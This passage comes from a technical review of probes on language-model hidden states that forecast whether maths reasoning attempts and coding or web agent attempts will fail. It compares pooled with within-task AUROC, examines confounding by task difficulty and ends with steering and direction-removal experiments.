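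This result comes from too few attempts to rule out a moderate gain. The baseline also did better without the official difficulty level (0.91 instead of 0.83), which suggests that such figures can shift considerably in a sample this small. For Gemma-4, the baseline already ranked all 16 test attempts perfectly, so the early signals could not improve on it. For Ministral-3, the early signals raised the AUROC from 0.69 to 0.76, but on only 17 attempts.

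The fifteen statistics also reduce the hidden states to a few measures of size and movement, so a linear probe on the full vectors might use information that is lost in the statistics. Bulut notes another limitation: the baseline used only the text of the problem, and a probe on the prompt's hidden state would have been stronger. But a stronger baseline would have made a gain even harder to find.

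### Rebuilding the four-token probe

Bulut's reconstruction of David's probe provides stronger evidence. David's original probe had reached an AUROC of 0.84 after four tokens, with one attempt per problem. Bulut used a public collection of answers to the 128 MATH problems by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model. The collection contained only text, so Bulut ran it through a compressed copy of the model to recompute the hidden states. The probe used the last four tokens at each of ten points, and Bulut tested it only on problems left out of its training.

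Bulut used eight attempts per problem to compute the pooled AUROC, and all 256 attempts at each of the 22 mixed problems to compute the within-task AUROC. The table shows six of the ten points.

| Tokens written | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.849 | 0.496 |
| 8 | 0.678 | 0.481 |
| 16 | 0.586 | 0.495 |
| 32 | 0.561 | 0.525 |
| 128 | 0.548 | 0.515 |
| 512 | 0.547 | 0.497 |

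After four tokens, the pooled AUROC almost matched David's, but the within-task AUROC was at chance, with an interval of 0.466 to 0.527. Differences in difficulty between problems could easily have produced the pooled figure. On the same attempts, predicting each outcome from the success rate of the other 255 attempts at that problem gave an AUROC of 0.981.

Some of the failure at token 4 may have been unavoidable, because reasoning models often open with the same few words, and two attempts that share their first four tokens have the same hidden states up to that point. The later rows are more informative because the texts have had time to diverge. The within-task AUROC stayed between 0.48 and 0.53 at all ten points.

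The pooled AUROC fell quickly in Bulut's reconstruction, whereas in David's original it stayed around 0.8 for roughly a hundred tokens. Bulut attributes the drop to information about the prompt fading from the most recent hidden states as the model writes. David used a different model and a much tighter token limit. Also, 87% of the attempts in Bulut's data came from the 22 mixed problems, which may have made the probe worse at ranking the others.

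The compressed copy of the model could also have lost a very weak signal. Its most likely next token matched the recorded one 90.6% of the time, so its hidden states were probably close to the original model's but not identical.

### Three problems out of 22

A probe trained on many problems may also miss attempt-level information because problem difficulty is the larger signal in its training data. Bulut checked this after seeing the main results. He subtracted the average hidden state of all attempts at a problem from each attempt's hidden state, then trained a new probe on the differences. The subtraction can change how attempts at the same problem are ranked only through its effect on training, because at test time it shifts all their scores by the same amount.

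The new probe was at chance after four tokens (0.490). It reached 0.556 after 32 tokens (interval 0.522 to 0.588), then stayed between 0.52 and 0.54. So there seems to be a small attempt-level signal that carries over to new problems.

Bulut then trained a separate probe for each of the 22 problems. After four tokens, three of these probes had AUROCs of 0.92, 0.84 and 0.78. When he shuffled the outcomes within each problem, the best of the 22 probes scored between 0.53 and 0.76, so at least the top two results are unlikely to be due to chance. In the two problems with the highest scores, failed attempts were at most a quarter as long as successful ones, because the model sometimes answered with hardly any reasoning. In the third, successes and failures were similar in length, but their content differed from the start.

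These three problems account for 84 of the 2,178 failures, so they barely affect Bulut's main average, which weights each problem by its number of failures. If the other 19 problems were exactly at chance, the average would be 0.51 with this weighting and 0.55 with all problems weighted equally.

### The same drop in four models

He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories*, found a similar drop with different models and tasks. They sampled 32 attempts per question from four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and trained a linear probe on the hidden state 15% of the way through each attempt. They compared its AUROC across questions with its AUROC among attempts at the same question. The table gives averages over the four models.

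| Questions | Across questions | Within a question |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| MATH | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Logical deduction | 0.72 | 0.52 |

The within-question AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.56 for eleven of the twelve combinations of model and dataset. The exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on GSM8K, where it was 0.62, almost the same as the AUROC across questions.

Attempt length could explain that exception. The checkpoint comes 15% of the way through each attempt, so its position can reveal the attempt's total length, and successes and failures can differ in length even on the same question. *Hidden States as Early Signals* (2026) reports one AIME problem on which Qwen3-4B-Thinking's failed attempts averaged 42,500 tokens and its successful ones 35,300. The other eleven results are more striking because the probe stayed near chance even though length might have helped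 it.

He and colleagues also stopped attempts early, added the words "The answer is" and sampled 128 completions. When they stopped near the start, almost none of the completions were correct, but a small neural network could already predict the final outcome well across questions. They take this as a sign that the network was using information about the question. The gap alone doesn't prove this, because an attempt can be on track to succeed long before the model can give the answer. But the network's AUROC also fell and then rose as the attempt went on, and the early fall resembles the one in Bulut's data and fits the same explanation.

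### The signal grows towards the end

He and colleagues then trained probes directly on pairs of attempts at the same question. If h⁺ is the hidden state of a successful attempt and h⁻ that of a failed one, the penalty for the pair is

−log σ(w·h⁺ − w·h⁻) = −log σ(w·(h⁺ − h⁻)).

If each state is the sum of a part that depends on the question and a part that depends on the attempt, the question's part is the same in h⁺ and h⁻ and cancels in their difference. Training therefore can't reward the probe for detecting how difficult the question is.

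They divided each attempt into phases and trained one probe per phase. The probes generally separated correct from incorrect attempts better in later phases, and in the last phase the within-question AUROC ranged from 0.61 to 0.94. An ordinary probe, trained on one attempt per question and read 25% of the way through, had AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.69. Most of the difference probably comes from where in the attempt the probe is read, because an ordinary probe read just before the answer reached as high as 0.92. The last phase ends just before the model states its conclusion, and by then the text often already contains the result of the calculation. These scores are therefore mainly evidence that a probe can check a nearly finished attempt.

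A simpler signal, how concentrated a model's next-token probabilities are, shows the same pattern. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied it in five models on AIME and GPQA-Diamond. One of their measures is the gap between the log-probabilities of the most likely token and the twentieth most likely, averaged over the whole answer. It ranked the successful answer above the failed one in 80.1% of pairs from different questions, but in only 58.3% of pairs from the same question. The pooled AUROC was 0.799, close to the first figure, because about 99% of the pairs came from different questions.

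Zhou and colleagues then measured certainty over only part of each answer. Certainty over the opening tokens was almost useless for ranking answers to the same question, though it did help to rank the questions by difficulty. Certainty over the closing tokens was more informative, but even over the tokens of the final answer, it had a within-question AUROC of only 0.633.

Right and wrong answers to the same problem can be hard for a probe to separate, even when the answers are complete. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* reports a pooled AUROC of 0.95 for a probe on finished answers by Qwen2.5-3B. On 18 problems with both right and wrong answers, the average error score was 0.55 standard deviations higher for wrong answers than for right ones. This corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65 if both sets of scores are normally distributed with equal spread. For three other models,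 the gap was between 0.13 and 0.69 standard deviations. For a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model, right answers had the higher average error score (a gap of −0.30), but 14 mixed problems were too few to distinguish this from no difference.

An experiment by Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, suggests why early signals are so weak. They took failed attempts by two Qwen3 models at hard maths problems, sampled new continuations from points along each attempt, and counted how many reached the right answer. In more than half of the failures, continuations almost never succeeded from any point, including the start. Other attempts became hopeless partway through, typically at a late step. The rest could still have succeeded from every point the researchers checked.

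When a model fails at a problem it can sometimes solve, the outcome is often undecided for much of the attempt. At best, a probe applied early in the attempt can estimate how often continuations from that point will succeed, and this rate may be similar for attempts that succeed and attempts that fail.

### Logic questions before any answer

Kirin found a much larger early signal. His earlier test on logic questions had often included text in which the model already stated its conclusion. For the new test, he kept only the first 48 tokens of each answer and used a program to exclude answers that stated a conclusion in those tokens. He chose 48 without looking at the outcomes, because it was the longest opening in which at least 75% of the training answers had not yet stated a conclusion. The probe used the average hidden state over the prompt and these 48 tokens.

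On 412 held-out answers, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in the tokens it had written. Much of this difference could come from the probe detecting how difficult the task is. Prompt length and the number of reasoning steps in the proof alone gave an AUROC of 0.686. When these two features were added to the baseline, the gain from hidden states fell from 0.243 to 0.073, and the interval for the smaller gain included zero.

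Kirin made this comparison after seeing the first result, so he planned a second test in advance, with 1,164 new questions that all needed three or four steps. The baseline combined token confidence with six facts about the question, and its AUROC was 0.681, almost the same as the probe's 0.683. Combining the baseline and the probe raised the AUROC to 0.734, a gain of 0.053 over the baseline, with an interval from −0.006 to +0.109. Whether the interval excluded zero depended on how the software divided the questions for cross-validation. One of the six facts was which option was correct. An operator wouldn't know this, so the baseline was stronger than any that could be used in practice.

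Comparing answers to the same question gave a clearer result. On the second set, 43 held-out questions had both right and wrong answers, which made 73 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of them (interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the baseline. When Kirin scored every answer with a probe trained on other questions, the right answer scored higher in 71% of 237 pairs on the second set and 68% of 209 pairs on the first.

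All these pairs exclude answers that did not reach a readable conclusion within the 448-token limit. Such answers made up about 30% of the second set, so accuracy over all running attempts could differ.

Two further tests were inconclusive. On 2,000 GSM8K problems, the probe scored the right answer higher in 53% of 253 pairs (interval 45% to 61%). The model was right about 95% of the time, so few problems had mixed results. With Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, an earlier version of the same model, the figure on the logic questions was 57% of 102 pairs (interval 46% to 67%). Kirin had to cut this model's answers after 32 tokens, and in most of the openings he read, it was still adding invented options to the list in the prompt instead of reasoning.

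### Why logic differs from maths

Kirin's 74% after 48 tokens may not contradict Bulut's results, where no average within-task AUROC exceeded 0.56 in the first 512 tokens, because the length limits were so different. Kirin's answers could be at most 448 tokens long, so 48 tokens was more than a tenth of the maximum. Bulut's model had a limit of about 32,000 tokens, so 512 tokens was less than 2% of it.

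The wrong answer also reached its conclusion before the right one did in 78% of Kirin's 237 pairs. The probe scored the right answer higher in 76% of those pairs, but in only 52% of the remaining 52 pairs. The probe therefore seems mostly to detect that the model is about to answer too soon.

The same pattern appears in two of Bulut's three exceptional problems, where the failed attempts were also much shorter. It also fits Kirin's result on GSM8K, where the time at which an answer reached its conclusion hardly separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.53, compared with 0.78 on the logic questions) and the probe was also close to chance. Kirin looked at timing only after seeing the main result, and Bulut's evidence comes from two problems, so this explanation still needs a separate test.

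Even if this explanation is correct, the signal is useful for forecasting, because the model almost always reached its conclusion after the 48 tokens that the probe used, and comparing attempts at the same task holds difficulty fixed. But it would help only on tasks where models fail by rushing, and it would miss failures where the model works carefully but makes a mistake halfway through.

### Could a reader of the text do as well?

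Hidden states improve this forecast only if they also outperform a good language model that reads the same 48 tokens. Kirin trained two such models, DeBERTa-v3-large (a BERT-type model) and Qwen2.5-1.5B. The table shows their AUROCs on held-out answers.

| Predictor | First set, all questions | Second set, all questions | First set, same question (57 pairs) | Second set, same question (73 pairs) |
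|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on hidden states | 0.758 | 0.683 | 0.719 | 0.740 |
| DeBERTa | 0.770 | 0.701 | 0.754 | 0.719 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.552 | 0.651 | 0.456 | 0.616 |

The probe and DeBERTa perform too similarly to tell from these samples which is better. On the second set, even a TF-IDF classifier scored the right answer higher than the wrong one in 75% of the same-question pairs. Hurried answers to these questions evidently differ from others in their wording.

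The first set gives some evidence for the hidden states. Over all its pairs, the probe beat DeBERTa by 0.096, with an interval from 0.029 to 0.163. Kirin treats this comparison as descriptive because he chose each predictor's settings once and used them for every fold. DeBERTa's result across questions also depended heavily on the labelling. When Kirin relabelled the first set by the first final answer in each text instead of the last, DeBERTa fell from 0.770 to 0.523, while the probe scored 0.777.

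For finished attempts, the advantage of hidden states over text features is also small. Subhnil and colleagues trained a small transformer, which is more flexible than a linear probe, on the hidden states of complete reasoning traces. Across problems, it had an AUROC of 0.81 for both Qwen3 models. A classifier using eleven features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger one. Both differences were below the 0.05 minimum the researchers had set in advance. For the larger model, the transformer gave a score of at least 0.5 to 47% of the failed attempts that had stayed within reach of a correct answer throughout.

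Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, compared finished programs written for the same problem. Their six main models were diffusion models, which write code by filling in masked text over several passes. The best probe for each had a within-task AUROC of roughly 0.68 to 0.82. In a separate test on 19 problems, a probe on one of these models, DiffuCoder-7B, reached 0.842, and the model's token entropy reached 0.838. For Qwen2.5-Coder, which writes from left to right, the model's confidence did better than the probe (0.703 against 0.677). The researchers picked the best layer using the same scores they report, which favours the probe in both comparisons.

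## Probes on agents that work over many steps

An agent is a language model connected to software, called a scaffold, that carries out the model's commands and returns the results. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, describe an agent's attempt as a series of steps. At each step, the model reads all the text so far and writes some reasoning and usually a command. The command's result, such as the contents of a file or an error message, becomes part of the text the model reads at the next step. Fixing a bug in a large program can take an agent dozens of steps.

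These responses contain information the prompt lacks. A bug report doesn't include all the code the agent will have to read, so a probe on the prompt can't detect that this code is unusually tangled. After a few steps, the agent has read some of it, and some of its commands may have failed. Hidden states from partway through an agent's attempt could therefore support better forecasts than states from early in a maths answer, where the only new text is the model's own.

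### How early agents go wrong

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,794 attempts at command-line tasks by seven models with three scaffolds. For each of the 1,184 failures, two annotators started from a language model's draft and marked the error that decided the outcome, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble. The median failed attempt lasted 27 steps. The decisive error came at a median of step 7, the point after which the agent never recovered came around step 12, and the first visible sign appeared around step 16.

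In one example, an agent had to build a website inside an existing project. At step 2, its command to move into the project's folder failed without printing an error message. The agent carried on as if the command had worked, writing every page in the wrong folder. Nothing looked wrong until step 23, when the version-control program Git reported that the folder was not part of a project.

The attempt was going wrong for about twenty steps without any error message. A probe on the hidden states might detect such a problem before it is obvious in the text. But the agent took the lack of errors as a sign of success, so its hidden states may not have reflected the mistake either.

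Zhao and colleagues tested how well another language model could catch failures by reading the text. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening steps of 600 attempts, half of them failures, and asked whether each attempt was already past recovery. When it said yes, it was right 82% of the time. It caught only 18.2% of the attempts that were past recovery when given only the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the task's main requirements. It flagged fewer than 9% of the failures before they were past recovery.

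An early error is also weaker evidence of failure than these figures might suggest, because 71% of the successful attempts contained at least one error that the agent later corrected. An observer who noticed a mistake at step 7 would still have to judge whether the agent would recover. The annotators knew how each attempt had ended when they chose the decisive error, so the failure may not have been predictable until well after step 7. Probes can also help diagnose failures in hindsight. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, used them to find the responsible step in transcripts of failed attempts.

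### Attempts diverge early, but outcomes may not

Bjarnason and colleagues ran several agents ten times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. Repeated attempts at a task usually diverged within the first 1% of the text. For one agent, the median pair of attempts first differed at the fifth token. At temperature 0, the attempts still diverged, at a median of token 56, because small numerical differences in the hardware and software changed a word.

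On one Django task, two attempts at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens. One then continued with "Let me search", searched a single file and failed. The other continued with "Let me check", searched a whole directory and succeeded.

Bjarnason and colleagues describe this as a small difference that cascaded into opposite outcomes. However, the agent did find the right file in the failed attempt. It failed because it later inserted the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program's syntax. The outcome may have been undecided until then, in which case no probe on the first hundred tokens could have forecast it reliably.

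Results vary a lot between attempts at the same task, so there is plenty for a forecast to predict. In one set-up, the agent DeepSWE-preview solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% in all five. On the 37.4% of tasks that make up the difference, five attempts would typically include both successes and failures.

### Reading the state of the program

A probe can also detect whether a coding agent's program currently works, rather than forecast the final outcome. One team recorded 22,714 attempts by two open-weight models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro. The team trained linear probes on the models' hidden states to identify four properties of the program the agent was editing. The table shows the AUROC at the best of five layers.

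| Property of the current program | Laguna, Verified | Qwen, Verified | Laguna, Pro | Qwen, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes its tests | 0.727 | 0.828 | 0.732 | 0.832 |
| Fails fewer tests than before | 0.708 | 0.808 | 0.722 | 0.841 |
| Breaks something that worked | 0.678 | 0.721 | 0.745 | 0.792 |
| Is syntactically valid | 0.571 | 0.587 | 0.779 | 0.737 |

Probes trained on shuffled labels scored about 0.5. The researchers say the scores for syntax were low because nearly all the programs were valid. That imbalance doesn't lower AUROC by itself, but it leaves few invalid programs for a probe to learn from.

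The states clearly contain information about whether the program works, but a probe could score well in several ways. The program starts with the bug the agent has to fix and can pass the tests only later in the attempt, so a probe could gain some accuracy by detecting how far along the agent is. It could also detect that the task is easy. If the agent has already run tests, the results are in the text, and the probe may simply be picking up those results, much as Zhang's probes checked answers the model had already written.

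The researchers also tested the probes on the benchmark not used to train them. The AUROC for the first two properties fell by only 0.04 to 0.09, to between 0.63 and 0.78. The probes had therefore learned more than which tasks in the training data were hard. But they may have learned general signs of progress or difficulty, which could also transfer between benchmarks.

### Looking ahead, or assuming that nothing changes

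The same team then trained probes to predict the state of the program up to 50 steps later. For Laguna, the AUROC for passing the tests fell steeply with distance:

| Steps ahead | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (during the edit) | about 0.77 | about 0.82 |
| 25 | about 0.55 | about 0.65 |
| 50 | about 0.52 | about 0.60 |

The researchers conclude that the hidden states contain information about edits up to roughly 25 steps before the agent makes them.

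This conclusion needs a stronger comparison than chance. A program's test results can't change until the agent edits it, and the median attempt contained only two edits, so the test result is often the same 25 steps later. A probe that detected only whether the current program works would therefore often predict the later result correctly.

A no-change baseline, which predicts that the current test result will persist, shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a researcher picks 1,000 moments from many attempts. The program passes its tests at 300 of them, and in 280 of those cases it still passes 25 steps later. It fails at the other 700, and in 140 of those it passes 25 steps later. Among the 420 moments followed by a pass, the program was already passing in a share a = 280/420 = 0.667. Among the 580 followed by a failure, it was passing in a share b = 20/580 = 0.034.

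If a probe detects only the current result, with an AUROC of A_now, its AUROC for the later result is

A_later = 0.5 + (A_now − 0.5)·(a − b).

With A_now = 0.77, this gives 0.5 + 0.27 × 0.632, or about 0.67. The probe would score well above chance 25 steps ahead without any information about future edits. The no-change baseline, which uses the actual current result (A_now = 1), would reach 0.82. Both numbers are higher than the measured values of 0.55 and 0.65. The example is invented, and the real a and b may be quite different, but it shows why a score above 0.5 is not enough evidence that a probe predicts the effect of future edits.

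A better test would include only moments when the program is failing and measure whether the probe can predict which programs the agent will later repair. The no-change baseline scores exactly 0.5 on this test because it always predicts continued failure.

Task difficulty could also contribute. Programs for easy tasks are more likely to pass 50 steps later than programs for hard ones, and a task's difficulty is the same however far ahead the probe predicts. Difficulty could therefore explain why the AUROC barely falls between 25 and 50 steps in the last rows of the table. On SWE-bench Verified, the probe has little predictive power left to explain at that distance.

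The longest look-ahead test also excluded every attempt shorter than 50 steps, which removed 40% to 60% of attempts. The researchers found the same decline when they limited the look-ahead to 15 steps, which kept at least 90% of attempts. Excluding short attempts therefore doesn't explain the decline, but the shorter test doesn't distinguish foresight from persistence.

### Predicting failure after one step

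In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast something more direct, whether the whole attempt will fail. They used two text environments. In TextCraft, the agent has to make an item by following recipes with several stages. In WebShop, it searches an online shop for a product that matches a request. They recorded 800 attempts by each of three small models in each environment, with eight attempts at each of 100 TextCraft tasks and four at each of 200 WebShop tasks.

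A separate logistic regression was trained for each of the first six steps, using the hidden state at the last token of the agent's action, and tested only on tasks it had not been trained on.

After one step in TextCraft, the probe had an AUROC of 0.86 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.81 for Qwen3-1.7B. In WebShop, the AUROC for Qwen3-1.7B was only 0.591 after one step but rose to 0.896 by step 3 and above 0.92 later, while the AUROC for Llama-3.2-3B stayed close to chance for the first two steps. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, the early probes reached 0.815 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.764 for Qwen3-1.7B.

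Ruan and colleagues compared the probe with a classifier that used five features of the agent's behaviour, such as the probability of its chosen words and the number of earlier steps that had produced an error. This classifier was barely better than chance after one step and became useful only around step 3 or 4. Adding the five features to the probe did not improve its predictions.

The behavioural classifier was at a disadvantage at step 1, because two of its five features summarise earlier steps, which didn't exist yet, and none of the five describes the task. The probe used a hidden state that reflects the whole prompt, including the item the agent had to make, so its early lead could come entirely from detecting which items are hard to make.

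Comparing the probe with a classifier that reads only the task description would have tested this. Such classifiers can work well for agents. Ge and colleagues, as cited by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, predicted success on unseen SWE-bench Verified tasks before the agent had started, with an AUROC of 0.786 from the problem statement and 0.841 with further information about the task.

Repeated attempts at the same task would give an even clearer answer. Ruan and colleagues recorded such attempts but report only AUROCs pooled across tasks. With 100 TextCraft tasks, at most 1% of the success–failure pairs come from the same task, so ranking those pairs perfectly rather than randomly would raise the pooled AUROC by at most 0.005.

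The rise from 0.591 to 0.896 in WebShop is the best evidence in these results that the probe picks up more than the difficulty of the prompt. The request was already in the text at step 1, so a probe that picked up only the request's difficulty should have worked at that step too. By step 3, the agent had seen search results and perhaps opened a product page.

Two explanations remain. The search results may show that the shop has few products that fit the request, which would make the task hard for every attempt. Or the agent may have opened the wrong product, which would be a problem specific to that attempt. Then the outcome may already have been nearly settled, because WebShop attempts end after at most ten steps and an agent can buy the wrong item soon after finding it.

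The AUROCs for later steps also leave out attempts that had already ended. More than a third of all attempts ended within two steps, most often in TextCraft.

### Ten attempts at each coding task

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues made the missing comparison for coding agents. They used ten attempts by Laguna and ten by Qwen3.6 at each of the 500 SWE-bench tasks, from the data used for the look-ahead results. After steps 1, 3, 5 and 10, they read the hidden state at four layers for the last token the model had written, and trained linear probes to predict whether the attempt would fail.

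For Qwen3.6, the within-task AUROC averaged 0.509 over 174 tasks that had both successes and failures. One combination of layer and step reached 0.551 and remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. For Laguna, the average was 0.513 over 142 tasks, and no combination was significant.

The probes could predict other information from the states almost perfectly, including the length of the text (R² up to 0.98) and the software project (AUROC up to 1.00). When the researchers added a feature that revealed the outcome, the probe's AUROC rose to 1.000. It fell to about chance when they used random noise or shuffled labels. A fault in the method is therefore unlikely to explain the weak results.

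The states' information about length turned out not to be an advantage. For Laguna, a baseline with only three features (the token position, its logarithm and the number of steps) had a higher pooled AUROC than the best probe at all four checkpoints:

| Steps completed | Lead of the length baseline over the best probe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.071 |
| 3 | 0.093 |
| 5 | 0.055 |
| 10 | 0.029 |

A probe with access to the length does worse than the length alone, probably because its 2,048 weights also fit accidental features of the training tasks. A model with only three inputs is much less able to fit such features.

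Among attempts at the same task, the length baseline was barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.502 to 0.503. Length is a sign of task difficulty here. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026), a study of how coding agents behave during an attempt, also found that harder SWE-bench tasks have longer attempts and more failures. Failed attempts tended to take more steps, but the step counts of failed and successful attempts overlapped, and the number of steps did not explain why a particular attempt had failed.

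The sample is too small for the near-chance results to rule out a weak signal. For Laguna, the standard error of the within-task AUROC was 0.0193, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a true AUROC of 0.554, about 2.8 standard errors above 0.5. A true AUROC that high or higher is unlikely, but one of 0.53 could easily have been missed.

Because of memory limits, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues left out every Laguna attempt longer than 16,000 tokens, which reduced the number of usable tasks from 203 to 142. The median attempt in the full collection, across both models and benchmarks, had about 36,000 tokens. The Laguna result may therefore describe mainly short attempts, and it could be different for long failures, in which an agent keeps repeating the same steps. However, they kept all the mixed tasks for Qwen3.6, and its average was no higher than Laguna's, which makes it less likely that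 the limit hid a strong signal.

### More steps, more signal

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained other predictors on about 80,000 coding attempts by three Llama 3 models. These predictors use the agent's visible behaviour, such as message length, repeated actions, error words and choice of tools, instead of hidden states. They show how the signal changes as an attempt proceeds.

| Steps completed | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
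|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| 5 | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| 10 | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| 20 | 0.746 | 0.653 |

By comparison, each task's success rate in the other attempts gave a pooled AUROC of 0.945, far above even the 20-step predictor.

The within-task column rises steadily, but the later rows leave out attempts that had already ended. Within-task AUROC also rose on a fixed set of attempts that all lasted at least ten steps, from 0.509 after one step to 0.598 after ten, so the loss of short attempts can't explain all of the increase. Training a predictor directly on pairs from the same task helped only a little early on, with AUROCs of 0.526 after one step and 0.547 after five.

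Forecasts don't always improve as the agent takes more steps. On 67,074 attempts by a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, the within-task AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.51 from step 2 to step 20, while the pooled AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.67. EarlyEval, a released early-warning system, gave similar results on these attempts. Its pooled AUROC was as high as 0.72 before the agent had done anything, when all attempts at a task necessarily had the same score. At the end of the attempts, its pooled AUROC was 0.77, but its within-task AUROC was still below 0.58.

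Nobody has yet shown whether hidden states follow the same pattern in long coding attempts. The probes on Laguna and Qwen3.6 stopped at step 10, and in the original collection roughly half the attempts lasted 50 steps or more. Behavioural features of the same agents' attempts were near chance at those early steps too, and reached 0.656 only on complete attempts. A probe at step 30 might do considerably better than 0.51 and might also beat the behavioural features, but the current data don't show either.

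### Stronger agents fail less predictably

A third collection contained attempts by 17 models in ten domains, with about three attempts per task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues again used visible behaviour. Stronger models tended to have lower within-task AUROCs (correlation −0.662). The weakest model had an AUROC of 0.832, and the two strongest had 0.444 and 0.490. After ten steps, the AUROC was also lower for the 405-billion-parameter Llama model (0.569) than for the 8-billion-parameter one (0.636).

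The figures for single models are imprecise. About 500 combinations of model and task have mixed results, or roughly 29 per model, and each combination contributes only two pairs. With 29 tasks, the standard error at chance is about 0.075, so the figures for the two strongest models are not clearly different from 0.5. The weakest model's 0.832 and the trend across all 17 models are much harder to attribute to luck.

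The cause of the trend is uncertain. Weak agents may fail in obvious ways, such as repeating a command that doesn't work. Strong agents may notice such errors and recover, so that their remaining failures come from subtler mistakes. That would fit Zhao and colleagues' finding that agents responded to an error signal before it was too late in 92% of successful attempts, compared with 37% of failed ones.

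The difference between strong and weak models may also come from the tasks rather than the agents. Within-task AUROC counts only tasks that an agent sometimes passes and sometimes fails, which are mostly the easy tasks for a weak model and the hard ones for a strong model. If failures on hard tasks are harder to detect in any agent, strong models would have lower AUROCs even if they behaved like weak ones. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues treat the result as an association, not a causal effect.

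### Why the near-chance results don't refute the others

The averages of 0.509 and 0.513 are compatible with the earlier probe results, even though part of the data is the same, because the probes predicted different things. A probe can reach an AUROC of 0.83 for whether the program passes its tests now and still forecast the final outcome no better than chance. Early in an attempt the program usually doesn't work yet, whether or not the agent will eventually fix it, so a probe could detect every broken program without predicting which ones the agent will repair.

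The conflict with Ruan and colleagues is more direct, because both teams predicted eventual failure from the first few steps. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues note the contrast and suggest that these predictions may reflect the difficulty of the task. Their evidence makes this a serious possibility for TextCraft and WebShop, but it comes from different agents and tasks. Ruan and colleagues used models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, whereas Qwen3.6 has 35 billion. If weaker agents fail more predictably, their hidden states may well distinguish successful attempts at a task from failed attempts at the same task.

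The length of the attempts also matters. A TextCraft attempt may end after two or three steps, so a bad first action can greatly reduce the agent's chance of success. In a coding attempt that lasts fifty steps, the agent may spend most of the first ten reading files. If it reads the same files in two attempts, a probe may find no relevant difference between them at that point.

Ruan and colleagues could settle much of this with the attempts they already have. If 50 of the 100 TextCraft tasks had four successes and four failures each, the within-task AUROC would have a standard error of about 0.03 for a probe at chance. That is small enough to distinguish a true value of 0.6 from chance. A value near 0.5 would mean that the 0.86 after one step came almost entirely from recognising hard tasks.

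## Experiments that change the state or restart the attempt

A probe can have a high within-task AUROC even if the hidden states it reads do not cause the outcome. To test for causation, researchers change the hidden states while the model is writing and check whether the results change. They can also rerun an attempt several times from a chosen point to estimate the chance of success from there, then compare the probe's forecast with that estimate.

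### When a hard task causes both

Suppose a model attempts 100 hard tasks and 100 easy ones, and fails 80% of the hard tasks and 20% of the easy ones. The value along a probe's direction is high on 90 of the hard tasks and 10 of the easy ones, but within each group it is unrelated to failure. Of the 100 attempts with a high value, 74 fail (72 hard and 2 easy). Of the 100 with a low value, 26 fail. Someone who thought the direction caused failures would expect lowering the value on every attempt to cut the total from 100 failures to 52 (26% of 200). But the total will stay at 100 if difficulty affects the outcome without acting through this direction.

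Comparing attempts at the same task rules out task difficulty as a common cause of the hidden state and the outcome, but other common causes remain. For example, a wrong number the model has already written can both shift the hidden state and lead to a wrong answer. Pushing the state back leaves that number in the text, where it can still lead to a wrong answer.

The direction would still be a useful warning, since 74% is much higher than 26%. Kirin compares such signals to a fuel gauge, which helps predict how a trip will end even though pushing the needle doesn't fill the tank. Conversely, a direction may change behaviour strongly when researchers push it, yet be useless for forecasting because it hardly varies between ordinary attempts.

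### Pushing a state or removing a direction

A typical steering experiment has four steps:

1. Choose a direction v and scale it to length 1. It can be the probe's weight vector, or the difference between the average states of successful and failed attempts.
2. Choose a layer and some token positions. During generation, replace each hidden state h there with h′ = h + α·r·v, where r is the typical length of the states and α is the strength. A negative α pushes the opposite way.
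3. Let the remaining layers compute from the changed state, and let the model write the rest of its answer.
4. Score the results by the usual rule and compare them with unsteered attempts at the same tasks. These tasks should have played no part in choosing v.

To remove a direction instead, researchers subtract the part of the state that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h·v)v.

If h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), then h·v = 3 and the result is (0, 4). A probe that reads only this direction now gives every attempt the same score. Other directions may still carry the same information, and later layers may restore it.

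*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* subtracts the direction that its probe associates with errors, using a version with adjustable strength, h′ = h − α(h·v)v. Setting α = 1 removes the direction exactly, α = 2 reverses its sign, and α = 8 would turn the 3 in the example into −21. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B was 53% without steering, 55% at α = 1 and 47% at α = 8. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 60%, 61% and 64%. Even with 200 test problems, each accuracy would have a standard error of about 3.5 points, so these changes could be due to chance.

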